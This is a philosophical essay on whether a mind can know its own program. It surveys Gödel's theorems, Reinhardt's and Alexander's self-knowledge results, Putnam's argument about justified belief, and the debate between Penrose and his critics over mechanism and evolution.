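Mind A doesn't have to know that program a is its own. It treats a as it would any other program, so the indexical gap doesn't protect A.

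Adding more machines to the circle doesn't help. Suppose A certifies B, B certifies C and C certifies A. B knows that C proves Con(W_a), and B has proved that C is consistent. B can then conclude, by the reasoning in steps 2 to 4, that W_a is consistent. A and B therefore certify each other, which we have just ruled out. We can shorten any longer circle in the same way, one machine at a time.

### Machines that know one another

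If certification never goes in a circle, a machine can know a great deal about other machines. Alexander proved this in *Self-referential theories* for infinite families of machines. Each machine has its own symbol for knowledge, so K₅φ means that machine 5 knows φ. The machines are ranked, with some below others, and the ranking must be well-founded, which means that no sequence of machines can keep descending forever. Some program must also be able to list which machines are below which.

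For every such ranking, there is a family of truthful machines in which each machine knows the exact program of every machine, including itself. Each also knows that the machines below it are truthful, but not that it is truthful itself. Alexander also describes a family in which each machine knows that it is truthful. It knows the exact programs of the machines below it and that they are truthful, but it doesn't know which program it has, only that it has one. So a truthful machine can't know both its own program and its own truthfulness, but another truthful machine can know both about it.

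Suppose machine 0 is below machine 1 in the family where every machine knows every machine's program, and both know PA's axioms. Machine 1 proves that machine 0 is consistent, meaning that machine 0 will never prove 0 = 1. Machine 0 can find this out because it knows machine 1's program and can run it until the program prints the proved sentence. Machine 0 still can't conclude that it is consistent, because it doesn't know that machine 1 is truthful. If it did, the two machines would certify each other. The student who checks the teacher's proof in ZFC is in the same position.

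The construction resembles the one for Alexander's single machine, except that one program lists what every machine in the family knows and records which machine knows each item.

It remains to check the axioms of trust, such as "if machine 0 knows φ, then φ", which machine 1 has. This is where Alexander uses the ranking. If any machine had a false axiom, there would be one with no other such machine below it. Every machine below that one would have only true axioms, and so would know only truths. The axioms of trust about them would then be true, and the other axioms are true for reasons that don't depend on the ranking. So no machine has a false axiom. (For the family in which machines know their own truthfulness, this is not enough, and Alexander adapts Carlson's method of dividing knowledge into stages.)

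In a ranking with no bottom, machine 0 might trust machine 1, machine 1 might trust machine 2, and so on forever. This chain has no circle, but it may also have no lowest machine with a false axiom, so the proof breaks down. Whether such a family can exist depends on what the machines' language can express. Alexander shows that it is impossible if the language includes a predicate for computable ordinals and the machines know some basic facts about these ordinals.

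A computable ordinal is one that a program can describe by working out which of any two numbers comes first. For example, the order 1, 2, 3, ... with 0 after all the others describes ω + 1. Each machine can prove that certain programs describe ordinals, and so certify those ordinals. If machine 0 knows machine 1's program and knows that machine 1 is truthful, it can write a program that places all the ordinals machine 1 can certify end to end and adds one more element. Machine 0 can prove that the result is an ordinal, and it is longer than any that machine 1 can certify. For each machine, consider the smallest ordinal longer than all those it can certify. This ordinal gets smaller every time we move from a machine to one that it trusts. A descending sequence of ordinals always ends, so the chain of trust must end too.

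Without the extra predicate, the machines can't express "this program describes an ordinal" in full generality, so the argument fails. Alexander proves, without giving an example, that some rankings with an endless descent then have truthful families. If only well-founded rankings had such families, we could define "well-founded" for listable rankings using only arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, which has been proved impossible.

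### Evidence instead of proof

A mathematician who can't prove that program e is theirs may still find evidence that it is. Gödel thought that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist "(and even be empirically discoverable)", in a remark that Hao Wang printed and Aldini and colleagues quote. In his view, nobody could prove that the machine was equivalent, or even that all its theorems in the most elementary part of number theory were correct. Shapiro agrees that such a mathematician may still have "very good inductive evidence" that they are e.

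For example, neuroscientists might extract a program from a mathematician's brain, run it on a thousand open problems, and write down which ones it solves. If the mathematician later solves exactly those, that is good evidence that the program is right.

Suppose that the program is e, that it really does match the mathematician, and that the evidence raises their credence in "I am e" to 0.9. (A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true.) The mathematician is certain that they prove only truths, so they are certain that if they are e, W_e is consistent. Their credence in Con(W_e) must therefore be at least 0.9. If they think W_e has an even chance of being consistent if they are not e, their credence in Con(W_e) is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

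If the mathematician could prove "I am e", they could also prove Con(W_e), which would lead to Gödel's contradiction. A credence of 0.95 in "I am e" doesn't lead to that contradiction. Program e prints the sentences that the mathematician can prove, and applying Gödel's reasoning to a probable premise shows only that Con(W_e) is probable, which doesn't prove it.

The laws of probability allow this credence too. Under these laws, the mathematician must be certain of whatever they can prove and reject whatever they can refute, but they can neither prove nor refute "I am e" or Con(W_e). Better evidence could raise the figures to 0.999 without contradiction.

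Evidence can tell the mathematician something about the problems they will never solve. If they are program e, then Con(W_e) gives them one of Gödel's absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. Such problems are unsolvable by proof, but evidence can still support an opinion about them. A mathematician with good evidence that they are e can therefore point to a particular equation and say that it is probably beyond human proof and that they probably know the answer.

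Reaching 0.9 may be difficult. In 1972, Kreisel considered whether experience could show that a formal system is sound. According to Buechner, he rejected as a sham the idea that people's confidence in such systems comes from past cases. People have little experience of establishing soundness by induction, so they don't know which statistical principles to use. The principles would also have to show that the evidence supports the whole system, not just part of it. Kreisel thought that people trust *Principia Mathematica*, the logical system of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, because they have thought about what its terms mean.

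Both points apply to a program found in a brain. As with Benacerraf's black box, rival programs will fit any finite number of tests. The mathematician can discount the contrived ones, as a physicist discounts the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, but that relies on a judgement about which hypotheses are plausible at the outset. Reflecting on meaning may not help either, because nobody wrote this program with a meaning in mind. These are reasons for caution about a credence of 0.9, but they don't show that it would be inconsistent or unreasonable.

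### Putnam's argument about justified belief

Putnam's *Reflexive reflections* (1985) goes further than Gödel and Shapiro by extending the limit from proof to justified belief. Its argument concerns a formal procedure, P, that describes how people ought to reason, from evidence as well as by proof. P may accept a sentence on the basis of given evidence. Putnam assumes that P, like any program, can be defined in mathematics.

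Gödel's method then yields a mathematical sentence that is true if and only if no evidence would lead P to accept it. Buechner, who sets out the argument in detail, calls this sentence the Computational Liar, or CL. Since P is supposed to describe justified reasoning, CL amounts to "No evidence justifies accepting this sentence."

If P accepts CL on some evidence, then CL is false, so P accepts a mathematical falsehood. If P accepts the negation of CL, then either the negation is false, or it is true and P also accepts CL, which is then false. A procedure that never accepts mathematical falsehoods must therefore leave CL undecided.

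Putnam next proposes a criterion: we are justified in accepting P as a description of our reasoning only if we are justified in believing that P does not accept CL. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Suppose that we are justified in believing that P correctly describes all justified reasoning.
2. By the criterion, we are justified in believing that P does not accept CL on any evidence.
3. But that is exactly what CL states, so we are justified in accepting CL.
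4. P covers all justified reasoning, so P accepts CL.

We can follow this reasoning ourselves, so we would be justified in believing both that P accepts CL and that it doesn't. Putnam concludes that if a formal procedure describes all our justified reasoning, we can't be justified in believing that it does.

Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't affect the mathematician who is 90% sure of being e. Program e lists what they can prove, while P also lists what they may believe on evidence. P might well list both "I am e" and Con(W_e) on the neuroscientists' evidence, since neither conflicts with anything P lists about itself. Putnam's conclusion is about a more ambitious discovery, in which a mind identifies a program for all its reasoning, including the reasoning behind the discovery.

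### How much of the argument survives

Putnam's criterion plays the same role as known factivity in Reinhardt's proof. Suppose we are justified in believing "if P accepts CL, then CL is true". Since CL is true only if P does not accept it, we can infer that P does not accept CL, which is what the criterion requires. The quoted conditional is an instance of the principle that whatever P accepts is true. That principle is natural for knowledge or proof, but people can have excellent evidence for something false.

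This matters most when we apply the argument to degrees of belief. In a note, Putnam suggests replacing "is justified" with "has instance confirmation greater than .5". The sentence then means roughly that no evidence makes that very sentence more likely than not, by P's standards. If some evidence does, the sentence is false, and P has given a false mathematical sentence better than even odds. Good reasoning sometimes leads to such mistakes. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that a certain sum connected with the prime numbers always stays within a certain bound. This held for every number anyone had checked, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that the sum eventually exceeds the bound. A person who gave the conjecture a credence of 0.8 before then had not reasoned badly.

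Someone could therefore have strong evidence that P describes their reasoning and also suspect that P is overconfident about some sentences, perhaps including this one. They would reject the criterion, so the contradiction would not arise. They would resemble Alexander's single machine, which knows its program but does not know that it is truthful. The criterion is more plausible for a description of how people *ought* to reason, which is what Putnam had in mind, because it would be strange to endorse a rule while expecting it to prescribe a belief one can see is false. But the question of which program a mind is running concerns how it does reason, including its errors.

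Buechner makes a different objection. Constructing CL requires expressing "evidence", "acceptance" and "justified" in arithmetic, and he doubts that anyone can do this. Kaplan and Montague could derive a paradox about knowledge because they had axioms for knowledge, but it is unclear what the axioms for justification would be. In his 2008 book on Putnam, Buechner tried several ways of formalizing justification. According to Hensel and Miłkowski's review of the book, *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* (2014), he found none that would keep the argument valid.

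Buechner considers a reply on Putnam's behalf that if arithmetic can't express justification, then no program can capture it, so the attempt to describe the mind as a program fails anyway. He answers that a notion can be formal without being expressible in arithmetic. But Putnam's argument starts by supposing that P describes justified reasoning. If P is a program that works on written evidence, then arithmetic can express "P accepts this sentence on some evidence" by the same coding that Gödel used for proofs. Buechner's doubt is more convincing as a doubt about the supposition, because we might understand everything P does and still disagree about whether the beliefs it accepts are justified.

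Buechner's other main objection is to a stronger claim, which he finds in Putnam's 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, that Gödel's theorems apply to every method of inquiry people have. He argues that if this were true, nobody could show that any method is consistent, including the methods Putnam used to reach this conclusion. The methods we use to establish something might also establish its opposite, so no belief would be justified. He therefore rejects the claim. If he is right, some methods are not subject to Gödel's theorems, and they might provide evidence, though not certainty, that our own program is consistent.

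A person who can't show that their methods are consistent may still be justified in using them, as mathematicians were when they used arithmetic for centuries before anyone thought of proving it consistent. Hensel and Miłkowski's summary of the objection, that Putnam's proof succeeds if and only if it fails, is therefore too simple. Buechner himself insists that justification in science doesn't require mathematical certainty, and he is more convincing when he applies this to psychology. A scientist who proposed a complete program for human thought would need the kind of evidence that supports other scientific theories, and Gödel's theorems don't rule that out.

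Acceptance on evidence also differs from proof because people can withdraw it when they learn more. If the neuroscientists' program failed on the next problem, the mathematician's credence of 0.9 would fall sharply. In *Normativity and mechanism*, McCarthy (2018) builds on Putnam's reply to Lucas and Penrose by considering models of mathematical reasoning that allow such changes of mind. He proposes a condition for the changes to be rationally coherent, and shows that if a mechanical rule governs them, the model can't capture certain very simple inductive inferences. If his condition is right, no program of that kind matches all of our reasoning from evidence, so a mind looking for its own program among them would not find it.

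## Does the result apply to real people and communities, or only to an idealized mathematician?

The mathematician in Reinhardt's theorems has unlimited time and memory, never makes a mistake and knows every truth of elementary logic. No real person is like this, so the theorems don't apply directly to anyone. Parts of them still carry over to real people and to mathematics as a shared practice.

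### A finite life's work

Suppose a mathematician called Ada proves exactly seventeen theorems in her life. A program that prints those seventeen sentences and stops has the same output as Ada, and so do infinitely many other programs. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines*, accepts that the same is true of everyone, since real people can establish only finitely many sentences of arithmetic and some algorithm generates them all. Mechanism is then trivially true if "output" means what people actually prove.

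Ada could even have known such a program while she was alive. She could have written down her seventeen theorems and proved that the whole list was true by repeating her proofs. That would have given her an eighteenth theorem, so she would have had to add a line to the program, but no contradiction would have followed. The idealized mathematician can't update a program in this way, because K already contains everything they could add.

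The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues, like Lucas, that human mathematical understanding is not computation. As Penrose (1996) reports it, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could have produced it, and nobody could tell from outside that the person was not a computer. Penrose replies that astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets. A long enough list would reproduce those too, but nobody concludes that we can learn nothing about the laws of motion from them.

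He adds that a list of ready-made answers would have to cover questions nobody asked. If an interview consists of twenty questions, each chosen from two, its transcript contains twenty answers, but a list that covers every possible interview must allow for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of questions. This is a good reason to consider what a person could have said as well as what they did say. But it doesn't show that the ability behind the answers isn't a program, since a short program can also answer questions nobody has asked it.

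### Time, mistakes and logic

Unlimited time and memory make the output infinite. Wright says we can do something "in principle" if we could do it in practice with some finite extension of our actual powers. On this definition, Ada can in principle read any program, however long. Wright concludes that Benacerraf's objection to Lucas fails, because it relies on the program being too complex for us to take in. This answers the suggestion about complexity, but not Gödel's argument, which doesn't depend on complexity.

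The assumption that the mathematician makes no mistakes keeps her output consistent. Suppose Ada lives forever and accepts everything that follows from what she has already accepted, but once mistakenly accepts a sentence that contradicts one of her theorems. Everything follows from a contradiction, so her output will contain every sentence. She could easily know a program that prints every sentence, but she would learn nothing about mathematics from it.

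Real mathematicians avoid this outcome because they don't draw every consequence, and because they withdraw theorems they find to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the gap in it eleven years later. Penrose regards such errors as correctable departures from an ideal standard of proof, and asks how people could recognise a standard beyond computation if they were computers themselves. But a machine can approximate a standard that it can't fully meet. For example, PA's program lists many truths of arithmetic, although no program lists them all.

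The assumption of unlimited logical ability matters less than one might expect. Reinhardt's argument against "I am this machine" takes six lines. Anyone who claims to know a program for everything they could ever prove, and also to know that they can prove only truths, can follow it in an afternoon. A person with limited logical ability might hold both beliefs for years without noticing that they conflict, as people do with other beliefs.

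### What could Ada have proved?

If Ada's program is supposed to match what she could have proved, we need to know what "could" means. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, considers several readings. It might mean that Ada already knows axioms and rules from which a given sentence follows. In that case, he argues, some program lists what she can prove. It might mean that she will eventually have such axioms, perhaps by reflecting on the ones she started with. Gödel preferred a reading like this because he thought the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". Or it might mean that Ada would have had such axioms if her life had gone differently.

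Horsten finds the reading about present axioms too narrow. He thinks we don't understand the reading about other possible lives well enough, because we know little about how far a person's abilities can grow and still be human. He therefore adopts Gödel's reading and assumes that time continues forever.

Shapiro argued in *Incompleteness, Mechanism, and Optimism* (1998) that the idealizations needed to make Gödel's theorem relevant take the question far from "anything anyone would recognize as mechanism". According to Raatikainen's summary of a later chapter in the collection *Gödel's Disjunction* (2016), Shapiro doubts that any notion of what idealized people can know is sharp and stable enough to support an argument against mechanism.

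For example, suppose we extend Ada's life to a thousand years. In one version, a conversation in year 300 leads her to accept a new axiom of set theory that settles some questions about whole numbers. In another, the conversation never happens and she never thinks of the axiom. Her memory and patience are the same in both, so giving her more time doesn't determine which sentences belong to K. We could include whatever she proves in any version, but then we have to decide which versions still count as Ada.

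Timothy Williamson thinks there is no principled place to stop. In *Absolute Provability and Safe Knowledge of Axioms*, he describes how mathematicians keep adding theorems to a body of knowledge that must have begun with first principles known without being derived from others. If we may start from axioms we haven't proved, a creature with a different mind might start from a truth that we could never establish. According to Raatikainen, Williamson concludes that every mathematical truth is provable in principle. K would then contain every truth of arithmetic, and no program could list them all. But mechanism would be false only because K covered so many possible minds, and a human brain might still be a machine.

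Wright anticipates the complaint that such arguments concern "supermen" instead of people. He replies that if no program could list what we can prove in principle, then no formal system would capture our ordinary concept of proof, and this would tell us something about ourselves as we are. This would be a good reply if we knew that extending someone's powers left their concept of proof unchanged. We can add memory to a calculator without changing its instructions, but it is unclear which changes to Ada would only give her more room to work and which would give her new insight.

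Koellner shares the worry about the terms of the debate. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, he compares joining it to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once we accept an implausible scenario. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) uses a richer system called DTK, in which "true" and "absolutely provable" can apply to sentences containing those words. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half, even with stronger principles about absolute provability.

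This failure has at least two possible explanations. The question of whether K has a program may have a definite answer that nobody can prove, and Raatikainen reports that Koellner takes a possibility of this kind seriously. Or K may be too indefinite for the question to have an answer. The results fit both explanations, though the second seems more natural to anyone who already finds Ada's thousand-year life hard to define precisely.

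The usual reason for keeping K is that opponents of mechanism need it. Lucas and Penrose claim that no program lists everything people can prove in principle, and this claim has no definite meaning unless "can prove in principle" has one. Koellner and other critics therefore grant the notion for the sake of argument.

Reinhardt's limit on self-knowledge applies to any K that satisfies his axioms, so we don't have to choose one definition of K. If there are ten acceptable ways to make "Ada could prove it" precise, and the axioms hold under all ten, then Ada doesn't know her program under any of them. It is harder to say whether the axioms hold for anything we would recognise as Ada.

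### Three mathematicians

Penrose's argument is about the understanding of the mathematical community as a whole, and he complains that his critics turn it into one about a person's private algorithm. It sounds absurd that he might come across his own algorithm, but less absurd that mathematicians might jointly understand the principles they share.

Suppose Ada, again with unlimited time, has two colleagues, Ben and Chloe, and their outputs in arithmetic are W_a, W_b and W_c. Together they can prove things that none of them can prove alone. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and in 1994 Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of the conjecture to complete the argument. Similarly, Ada might prove a sentence φ, Ben "if φ, then ψ", and Chloe "if ψ, then χ", although none of them can prove χ alone.

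A closed community of machines is itself a machine. We can write a program p that runs a, b and c side by side, collects the sentences they print, and prints everything that follows logically from them. Anyone who has the numbers a, b and c can calculate the index p. If the three also give one another new ideas, p has to simulate their conversations as well, which a program can do as long as each of them responds mechanically to the others.

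A group can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. If Ada's axioms are PA and Con(PA), and Ben's are PA and the negation of Con(PA), each of them is consistent, but their pooled output contains every sentence. Suppose instead that all three prove only truths. Then W_p contains only truths, and by the second incompleteness theorem it doesn't contain Con(W_p). If W_p is everything they can prove together, neither the group nor any member can prove Con(W_p).

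For example, suppose Ada works in PA, Ben in second-order arithmetic and Chloe in ZFC. Chloe can prove every sentence of arithmetic that the others can, so the pooled output is the same as hers. Ben can prove that Ada's program prints only truths, and Chloe can prove this about both Ada's and Ben's, but none of the three can prove it about Chloe's.

Every closed community that proves only truths has at least one member, like Chloe, whose program the whole community can't prove sound. If the three could together prove that a, b and c print only truths, they could prove the same about p, because whatever follows logically from truths is true. They would then have a proof of Con(W_p), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The members can't avoid this by certifying each other in a circle, since machines that prove each other's consistency are inconsistent.

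### Could a member know the community's program?

If Ada knows the programs of all three members, she can know that p lists what they can prove together. She can't prove that p prints only truths, but this is less strange than being unable to prove it about herself, because she may trust her own axioms and doubt Chloe's. A community in this position is like Alexander's machine, which knows its program but doesn't know that it is truthful. The conflict returns if the community can also prove that whatever it proves is true, because Reinhardt's argument also works when K means "we can prove".

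Penrose expects the community's methods to be knowable because he thinks mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing" when they give proofs, rather than following some unfathomable algorithm. Textbooks and journals make shared methods much easier to study than anyone's private thoughts. But by Gödel's argument, if a textbook contained all the methods mathematicians could ever use, they couldn't prove those methods were sound. Penrose thinks it very unlikely that our methods are like this, partly because he doesn't see how natural selection could have produced such a program.

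He also has an argument that is meant to work even if nobody claims to know the program. He writes "I am F" to mean that the formal system F contains every method of proof open to people. A mathematician then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. What people can prove is true, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. This axiom is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
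3. The consistency sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from "I am F". If I am F, then F′ contains both my methods and this assumption, so F′ can prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Line 2 is the weak point. If "sound" covers sentences about what people can prove, such as "I am F" itself, the argument comes close to the paradox in Benacerraf's appendix. Penrose tries to avoid this by applying "sound" only to P-sentences, which state that a particular program never stops. But a system can be sound in this sense and become inconsistent when we add a true sentence to it.

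Even if F is sound for P-sentences and "I am F" is true, F′ may not be sound. For example, PA with the negation of Con(PA) proves no false P-sentence, because if a program does stop, PA can prove that it stops, and the system would be inconsistent if it also proved that it never stops. Yet adding Con(PA), which is true, produces a contradiction. Koellner finds that the argument needs unrestricted notions of truth and provability, and proves that it is invalid in DTK, which has both.

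### Communities that change

Real communities also receive information from outside. Suppose all the members are machines, and each year a truthful visitor tells them whether the next program on the list of all programs ever stops. If they adopt every answer as an axiom, then over an infinite future they accept the complete solution to the halting problem, which no program could produce. They may know exactly how each member works, but there is no program for their total output, so the question of whether they could know their program doesn't arise.

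They do have a program in any given year, because they have received only finitely many answers. If they can prove this year's program sound, then, as with the textbook, it omits something they can already prove.

A community might also add axioms by its own reflection. Horsten points out that if it adds infinitely many in an irregular way, we can't say how complicated the resulting set will be. We can say more about systematic methods, such as starting with PA, adding the principle that PA is sound, then adding the same principle for the enlarged system, and so on. After all the finite stages, the community could combine the results at stage ω and continue through later ordinals. Feferman proved in 1962 that some path of this kind reaches every truth of arithmetic.

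To follow that path, the community would need time for stages beyond all the finite ones, and would have to recognise which programs really describe ordinals. It can't prove this for many of the programs involved. If it proceeds only to stages it has already proved legitimate, a program can again list its total output, and the limit applies. Horsten concludes that irregular methods are too obscure to tell us much, while the known systematic ones don't take the community beyond what a machine can do.

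Communities also withdraw claims, as mathematicians did with Kempe's proof. Because of this, the beliefs they finally settle on can be too complicated for any program to list. Suppose a community starts by believing, of each program, that it never stops. It then runs all the programs in parallel and withdraws its belief about any program that stops. The beliefs it keeps forever are exactly the true ones, and no program can list them, even though the community followed a mechanical rule. Putnam and E. Mark Gold both studied rules of this kind in 1965.

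The limit on self-knowledge still applies to a community that changes its mind. Arithmetic can express "this rule accepts the sentence at some point and never withdraws it", and Reinhardt's theorem about knowing that a program is correct applies to any property arithmetic can express. So if the rule finally accepts everything the community can prove, the community can't prove that everything the rule finally accepts is true. Penrose likewise notes that Gödel's kind of reasoning applies to systems that are not computational.

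The membership may not be fixed either. We can calculate p only if we know who belongs, or at least have a program that lists the members. In a paper on epistemic arithmetic, Horsten reads K as "possibly, some mathematician has a proof". Nobody has a list of all possible mathematicians, or even of the people who will take up the subject in the next century. To know the program for everything mathematicians will ever prove, a present member would have to predict who will join and what they will think of, which is difficult for reasons that don't depend on Gödel's theorems.

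## Could natural selection have produced a program for mathematics that we cannot know?

A mathematician might be a machine that cannot prove its own program is sound. Penrose accepts that Gödel's theorem leaves this possibility open, but in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he argues that it is not believable, because neither natural selection nor engineers could have produced such a program. The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on the book in 1995, and Penrose replied to them in January 1996.

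### Penrose's three cases

Penrose takes Gödel's theorem to prove that mathematicians don't discover truths by following a program they can know to be sound. None of the nine commentators disputed this, as he points out in his reply. If mathematical ability is a program all the same, he sees three cases:

- People could know the program and know that it produces their mathematics. Penrose thinks they would then have to believe that it is sound, because it would be unreasonable to doubt the basis of their own firmest beliefs.
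- People could know the program, in the sense of reading and understanding its instructions, but not know that it produces their mathematics or that it is sound.
- People could not know the program at all, because it works unconsciously and is too complicated for anyone to fathom.

Gödel's theorem excludes only a program that people know to be sound, so Penrose needs other arguments against the rest. To argue against a program that people could read, he considers the theorem-proving machine that Gödel thought might be empirically discoverable, and calls it T. He argues that mathematicians could write T as a system of axioms and rules. They could see that each axiom is true, and they would hardly rely on a rule they found dubious. They could therefore see that T is sound, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

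The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this part of the book is among its least convincing. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics* that T might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a sentence and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

Converting the program into a formal system can reveal little, as a method devised by the logician William Craig shows. If the third sentence the program accepts is s, we take "s and s and s" as an axiom, with three copies because s came third, and we treat every other accepted sentence the same way. To check a proposed axiom, we count the copies, run the program until it has accepted that many sentences, and see whether the last one matches. This gives a proper formal system with the same consequences as the program, but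 nobody could see that all its axioms are true without already knowing that the program accepts only truths.

Penrose replies that without a strong prior belief in computationalism, there is no good reason to expect a program like T to exist. In his commentary, Feferman describes the same possibility more cautiously, in terms he takes from the philosopher George Boolos: there may be Diophantine problems that nobody can ever solve. Penrose admits that T doesn't seem out of the question in these terms, and says he wanted to bring out its improbable implications. But given T, anyone can write down such a problem. Much of the improbability therefore seems to come from how the possibility is described.

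### What our ancestors needed

Penrose's argument against a program that nobody could know is about its origin. He had already discussed consciousness and natural selection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and his reply in *Psyche* gives the argument in outline. In full, it goes like this:

1. Mathematicians can settle questions that ZF, a standard system of set theory, leaves open. A program for their ability would have to answer these questions correctly.
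2. Natural selection builds an elaborate, specialised ability only if earlier versions of it helped their owners to survive and have children.
3. Questions beyond ZF made no difference to whether our remote ancestors survived.
4. So natural selection did not build a special program for answering them.
5. It could have favoured a general ability to understand, which was useful in daily life and also works in mathematics. But no program has this ability.
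6. So mathematical ability is not a program.

The puzzle about our ancestors long predates Penrose's version. Alfred Russel Wallace, who developed the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in 1889 that it could not explain mathematical ability, and suggested a spiritual cause instead. *The brain's versatile toolbox* describes the same puzzle without mentioning Gödel. The human brain reached its modern form between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, long before agriculture or writing, and skill in astrophysics would not have helped foragers have more children.

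Natural selection could have produced mathematical ability by favoring general reasoning. A hunter may reason that a deer crossing here would have left tracks in the mud. The mud is smooth, so the hunter concludes that no deer crossed. Gödel's proof uses the same inference: if Peano arithmetic (PA) proved its Gödel sentence G, PA would be inconsistent, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This inference is valid for any subject. Selection for tracking deer could therefore produce a rule of reasoning that never fails in mathematics, although no ancestor used it there.

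Penrose agrees that selection favoured a general ability, so he and his critics disagree only about whether a program could have it. He argues that if understanding is a program and is as simple as it seems, people could know the program and Gödel's argument would apply. If the program is instead specialised and immensely complicated, he argues, natural selection would not have built it.

The dilemma leaves out two possibilities. First, people may know a simple program without knowing that it is sound, like the mathematician limited to PA. Second, a program can start out general and become complicated through learning. People learn set theory from teachers and books that build on thousands of years of other people's work, so natural selection had to provide only the ability to learn it.

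A few lines of code can also go beyond ZF, by starting with ZF and repeatedly adding a sentence stating that the system built so far is consistent. If ZF is sound, every added sentence is true, and none of them can be proved in ZF.

*Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) describes a mathematician who extends PA in this way, through stage ω and beyond. Each step looks as safe as the one before. But if she ever formalizes all of her reasoning, including her willingness to trust each new system, the resulting system will prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. If she stops short of that, some program lists everything she can prove. Chalmers similarly suggests that the last rule we can use correctly may be slightly too complex for us to see that it is valid.

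The evolutionary argument depends on the premise that no program can have a general ability to understand, and evolution doesn't support this premise. Selection acts on what animals do, and our ancestors met only a limited number of problems, none of them very long. A program that handled those problems well would have helped them as much as an understanding that goes beyond computation. Penrose bases the premise on Gödel's theorem, so the evolutionary argument isn't an independent argument against a mechanical mind.

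### Does the program have to be sound?

The argument also assumes that the program would have to be right about questions far removed from ancestral life. McDermott (1995), a computer scientist, rejects this assumption in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*. ([STAR] stands for a symbol that Penrose attaches to statements a robot considers unassailable.) McDermott accepts that mathematicians don't follow a program they know to be sound, but he doesn't think this counts against AI, because nobody should have expected them to follow a sound program.

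Penrose argues that a mind which believed it ran a certain program would have to believe that the program was sound. McDermott replies that this confuses a program with a system of axioms. A computer that contradicts itself on one subject can still be reliable on another. For example, a program could correctly deny that the earth is flat but both assert and deny every other statement put to it. If someone gave McDermott a program listing and claimed that it embodied him, he says he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct, "quite the contrary!"

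Penrose answers first that mathematicians can correct their errors, and second that the whole of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. The second answer is too strong. Engineers could go on building bridges if a contradiction turned up in the theory of very large infinite sets, as they did when Bertrand Russell found one in Gottlob Frege's system in 1901.

The appeal to correction still appears in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which says Penrose holds that if any procedure in a "knowably sound" set were wrong, someone would eventually discover the error. This is partly right for P-sentences, the claims that particular programs never stop. Given a program e, we can write an error search that runs e and every program that e claims will never stop. If one of those programs stops, the search reports the mistake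 and stops. The search will eventually find a mistake if there is one, but however long it runs without finding one, it doesn't show that e is sound.

Natural selection is even less able to find such mistakes. Suppose that a program stops after 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The belief that it never stops is false, but it could not have made any of our ancestors less likely to survive or reproduce. Selection did not test human reasoning on most questions of this kind. If our reasoning is sound on all of them, this must be either because its rules are general, as in the hunter's inference, or because of luck.

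Chalmers doesn't want to defend AI by claiming that human mathematical reasoning is unsound. If Penrose's only mistake were to assume that it is sound, then no sound program could match our arithmetical ability, and our errors would somehow be essential to that ability. Chalmers finds this implausible and grants that people have a sound underlying ability, even if they sometimes misapply it. A defender of mechanism can grant this too, because Gödel's argument doesn't rule out that the ability comes from a sound program.

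### Knowing a program by how it learned

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected that brains mostly use "bottom-up" methods, which improve with experience, while Penrose seemed to have in mind "top-down" methods, which someone designs for a particular problem and knows will work. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), Penrose says this is a genuine point but that his argument covers learning too.

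A simple learning procedure can produce a result that is hard to explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson reported an experiment in which a computer evolved designs for a circuit to tell two tones apart, keeping the better ones and varying them at random. After a few thousand generations the circuit worked, but it was very hard to explain how. Some of its parts had no visible connection to the rest, yet it worked less well without them. Similarly, engineers know the procedure used to train a neural network but often can't explain how the trained network works.

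Penrose accepts that learning could give a robot an almost unimaginably complicated program. He therefore applies Gödel's argument to the procedure that made the robot. The robot's engineers would know this procedure, even if it included neural networks, random choices and a simulated environment. The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the commentators, had claimed in 1988 that people already knew, in effect, the necessary mechanisms.

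Suppose the robots put a star on every mathematical statement they consider unassailable. From a description of the procedure that made them, we can define a formal system that proves whatever follows from the starred statements. If the robots believe that this procedure made them, and trust their own stars, they will conclude that the system is consistent. They should then star its consistency sentence, which the system can't prove. This is a contradiction, because the system proves every statement they star. Penrose concludes that no such procedure could produce robots with human mathematical understanding.

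Penrose is right that a complicated program need not be unknowable. Suppose a learning procedure L, given a complete record x of a robot's experience, produces the robot's final program. Then "run L on x, and do whatever the resulting program does" is itself a program that produces the same output as the robot. Anyone who has L and x can work out the index of this program without reading the final program. Tim Maudlin mocked the idea that a robot could easily understand its own algorithm, but as Penrose replied, the robot needs to understand only the procedure that produced the algorithm.

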